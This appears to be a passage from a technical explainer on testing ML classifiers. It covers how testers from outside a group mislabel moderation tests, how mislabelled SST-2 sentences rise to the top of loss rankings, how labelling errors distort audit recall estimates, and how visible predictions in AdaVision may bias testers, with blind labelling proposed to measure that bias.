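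The disagreement matters more when testers judge on behalf of a group they don't belong to. In the AdaTest study of acceptable political statements that a moderation model marks as toxic, half of the participants were progressive and half were conservative. They expressed their own side's views on one topic and posed as someone from the opposite side on the other.

Ribeiro and Lundberg then asked six more people whether they could see themselves appropriately posting the statements written for their own side. These raters approved statements by people posing as members of their side about half as often as statements by actual members. The ratio is approximate because there were only six raters.

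If members of a group would not consider a statement appropriate, the moderation model may have been right to flag it, and the label "fail" is then wrong by the group's own standard. A triage classifier trained on an outsider's labels learns the outsider's idea of the group, so the outsider will tend to agree with its predictions. Suppose the classifier flags 200 tests and an outsider labels 80 of them "fail", a precision of 40%. If the group's members would reject half of those 80 labels, the precision by their standard is 20%. Having members of the group label a random sample would reveal the problem, while collecting more labels from the outsider would not.

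Majority voting can hide the same problem. If only one of three labellers belongs to the group, the other two can outvote them every time. Training a separate classifier on each group's labels keeps the disagreement visible, although each classifier then has fewer labels to learn from. Ribeiro and Lundberg suggest finding testers from the groups that a model's failures could affect. In the worked example, people with the identities mentioned in the sentences would judge at least some of the tests.

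### Wrong labels at the top of the ranking

Berrada and colleagues found only one case in which active testing did badly, and mislabelled examples caused it. The dataset, SST-2, contains sentences from film reviews that people labelled positive or negative. From a pool of 10,000 sentences, the researchers inspected those on which the target model had the highest loss, meaning that it gave the dataset's label a very low probability.

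| Probability the model gave the dataset's label | Sentences | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7% | 45 | 75% |
| Below 5% | 136 | 67% |

Removing the 45 sentences reduced the problem, and removing all 136 solved it.

A very high loss means that either the model is confidently wrong or the label is wrong. A strong model is rarely confidently wrong about an easy sentence, so many of the very high losses on easy sentences come from wrong labels. Any ranking based on the gap between the model's output and the expected answer will therefore bring wrongly labelled tests to the top, as AdaTest's failure score does with tests whose expected answers are wrong. If the tester overlooks the mistake and labels such a test "fail", the triage classifier will move similar tests up the list.

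Active testing has to choose sentences before anyone sees their labels, so it probably failed for a different reason. It rarely selects a sentence on which a strong surrogate and the target model confidently agree, so it gives a very large weight to the loss on any such sentence it does select. If the label is wrong, that loss is also large. This would explain why a smaller surrogate, which probably agreed less with the target model, worked well on the same data.

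Relabelling the top of such a ranking is an efficient way to find mistakes. Someone who reread those 136 sentences, 1.4% of the pool, would find about 91 wrong labels. Deleting the sentences is quicker, but it would also remove about 45 that had correct labels. These 45 are the target model's most confident real errors, which a tester looking for failures would most want to keep.

A tester can apply the same idea to user labels by comparing each label with the prediction of a classifier trained without that test, then rereading the tests where the two disagree most. These tests would also include the first failing compliment in the worked example, because the classifier would predict that it passes, so the tester shouldn't change labels automatically.

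#### Why mistakes matter most in an audit

Labelling mistakes distort estimates more among the set-aside tests, where real failures are rare. Suppose the tester mislabels 2% of tests at random. Among the 200 flagged tests, about two passes become failures and about two failures become passes, so the failure count hardly changes. An audit sample of 100 set-aside tests contains 2.5 real failures on average, but the tester will also mark about two passes as failures. The tester would then estimate about 35 missed failures instead of 20, and a recall of 70% instead of 80%.

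Rereading every "fail" in the audit sample, usually only four or five tests, would correct most of this error. Someone who knows that all of them were labelled "fail" may be too quick to overturn the labels, so it helps to mix in some passes and hide the original labels.

### Does a displayed prediction sway the tester?

AdaVision shows its predicted label next to each test for the tester to confirm or correct. This saves effort, but a tired or uncertain tester may accept a wrong prediction. Shankar and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied too much on AI systems. The user study by Gao and colleagues doesn't show whether this happened with AdaVision, because it measured how many failures people found, not whether the predictions changed their labels.

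If testers accept wrong predictions, the classifier will look better than it is. The table shows the effect in the worked example, assuming the tester labels all 1,000 tests with the predictions visible and makes no other mistakes.

| Share of wrong predictions accepted | Apparent accuracy | Apparent precision | Apparent missed-failure rate | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 40% | 2.5% | 80% |
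| 20% | 89% | 52% | 2.0% | 87% |
| 50% | 93% | 70% | 1.25% | 93% |

Every measure improves, although the classifier's predictions are the same in all three rows. The accepted mistakes also become training labels, so the next version of the classifier is trained on the previous version's errors.

#### Labelling a random share blind

The tester can measure this influence by having the program hide the classifier's prediction on a random share of the tests. The program should also put these tests in random positions, since a place at the top of the list hints that the test will fail. It then compares how often the tester agrees with the classifier when the prediction is visible and when it is hidden. Because the program chose the hidden tests at random, a clear difference shows that the display is influencing the labels.

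Small effects take many labels to detect. If the tester agrees with 90% of visible predictions and 84% of hidden ones, they need about 490 tests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is almost the whole pool in the worked example, so the tester would have to combine results from several pools.

Protecting only the estimates takes far fewer blind labels. The tester can label all of the audit sample and any validation data without seeing the classifier's predictions, and leave the predictions visible elsewhere. Visible predictions may still distort the training labels and produce a worse classifier, but the tester can use the blind labels to measure how often that classifier is wrong.

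Another option is to show the prediction only after the tester has answered, and let the tester change the answer. This can catch careless mistakes. But if the tester reconsiders only the answers that differ from the prediction, the final labels will agree with the classifier more often than the first answers did. The program should therefore save both answers and use the first to measure the classifier's accuracy.
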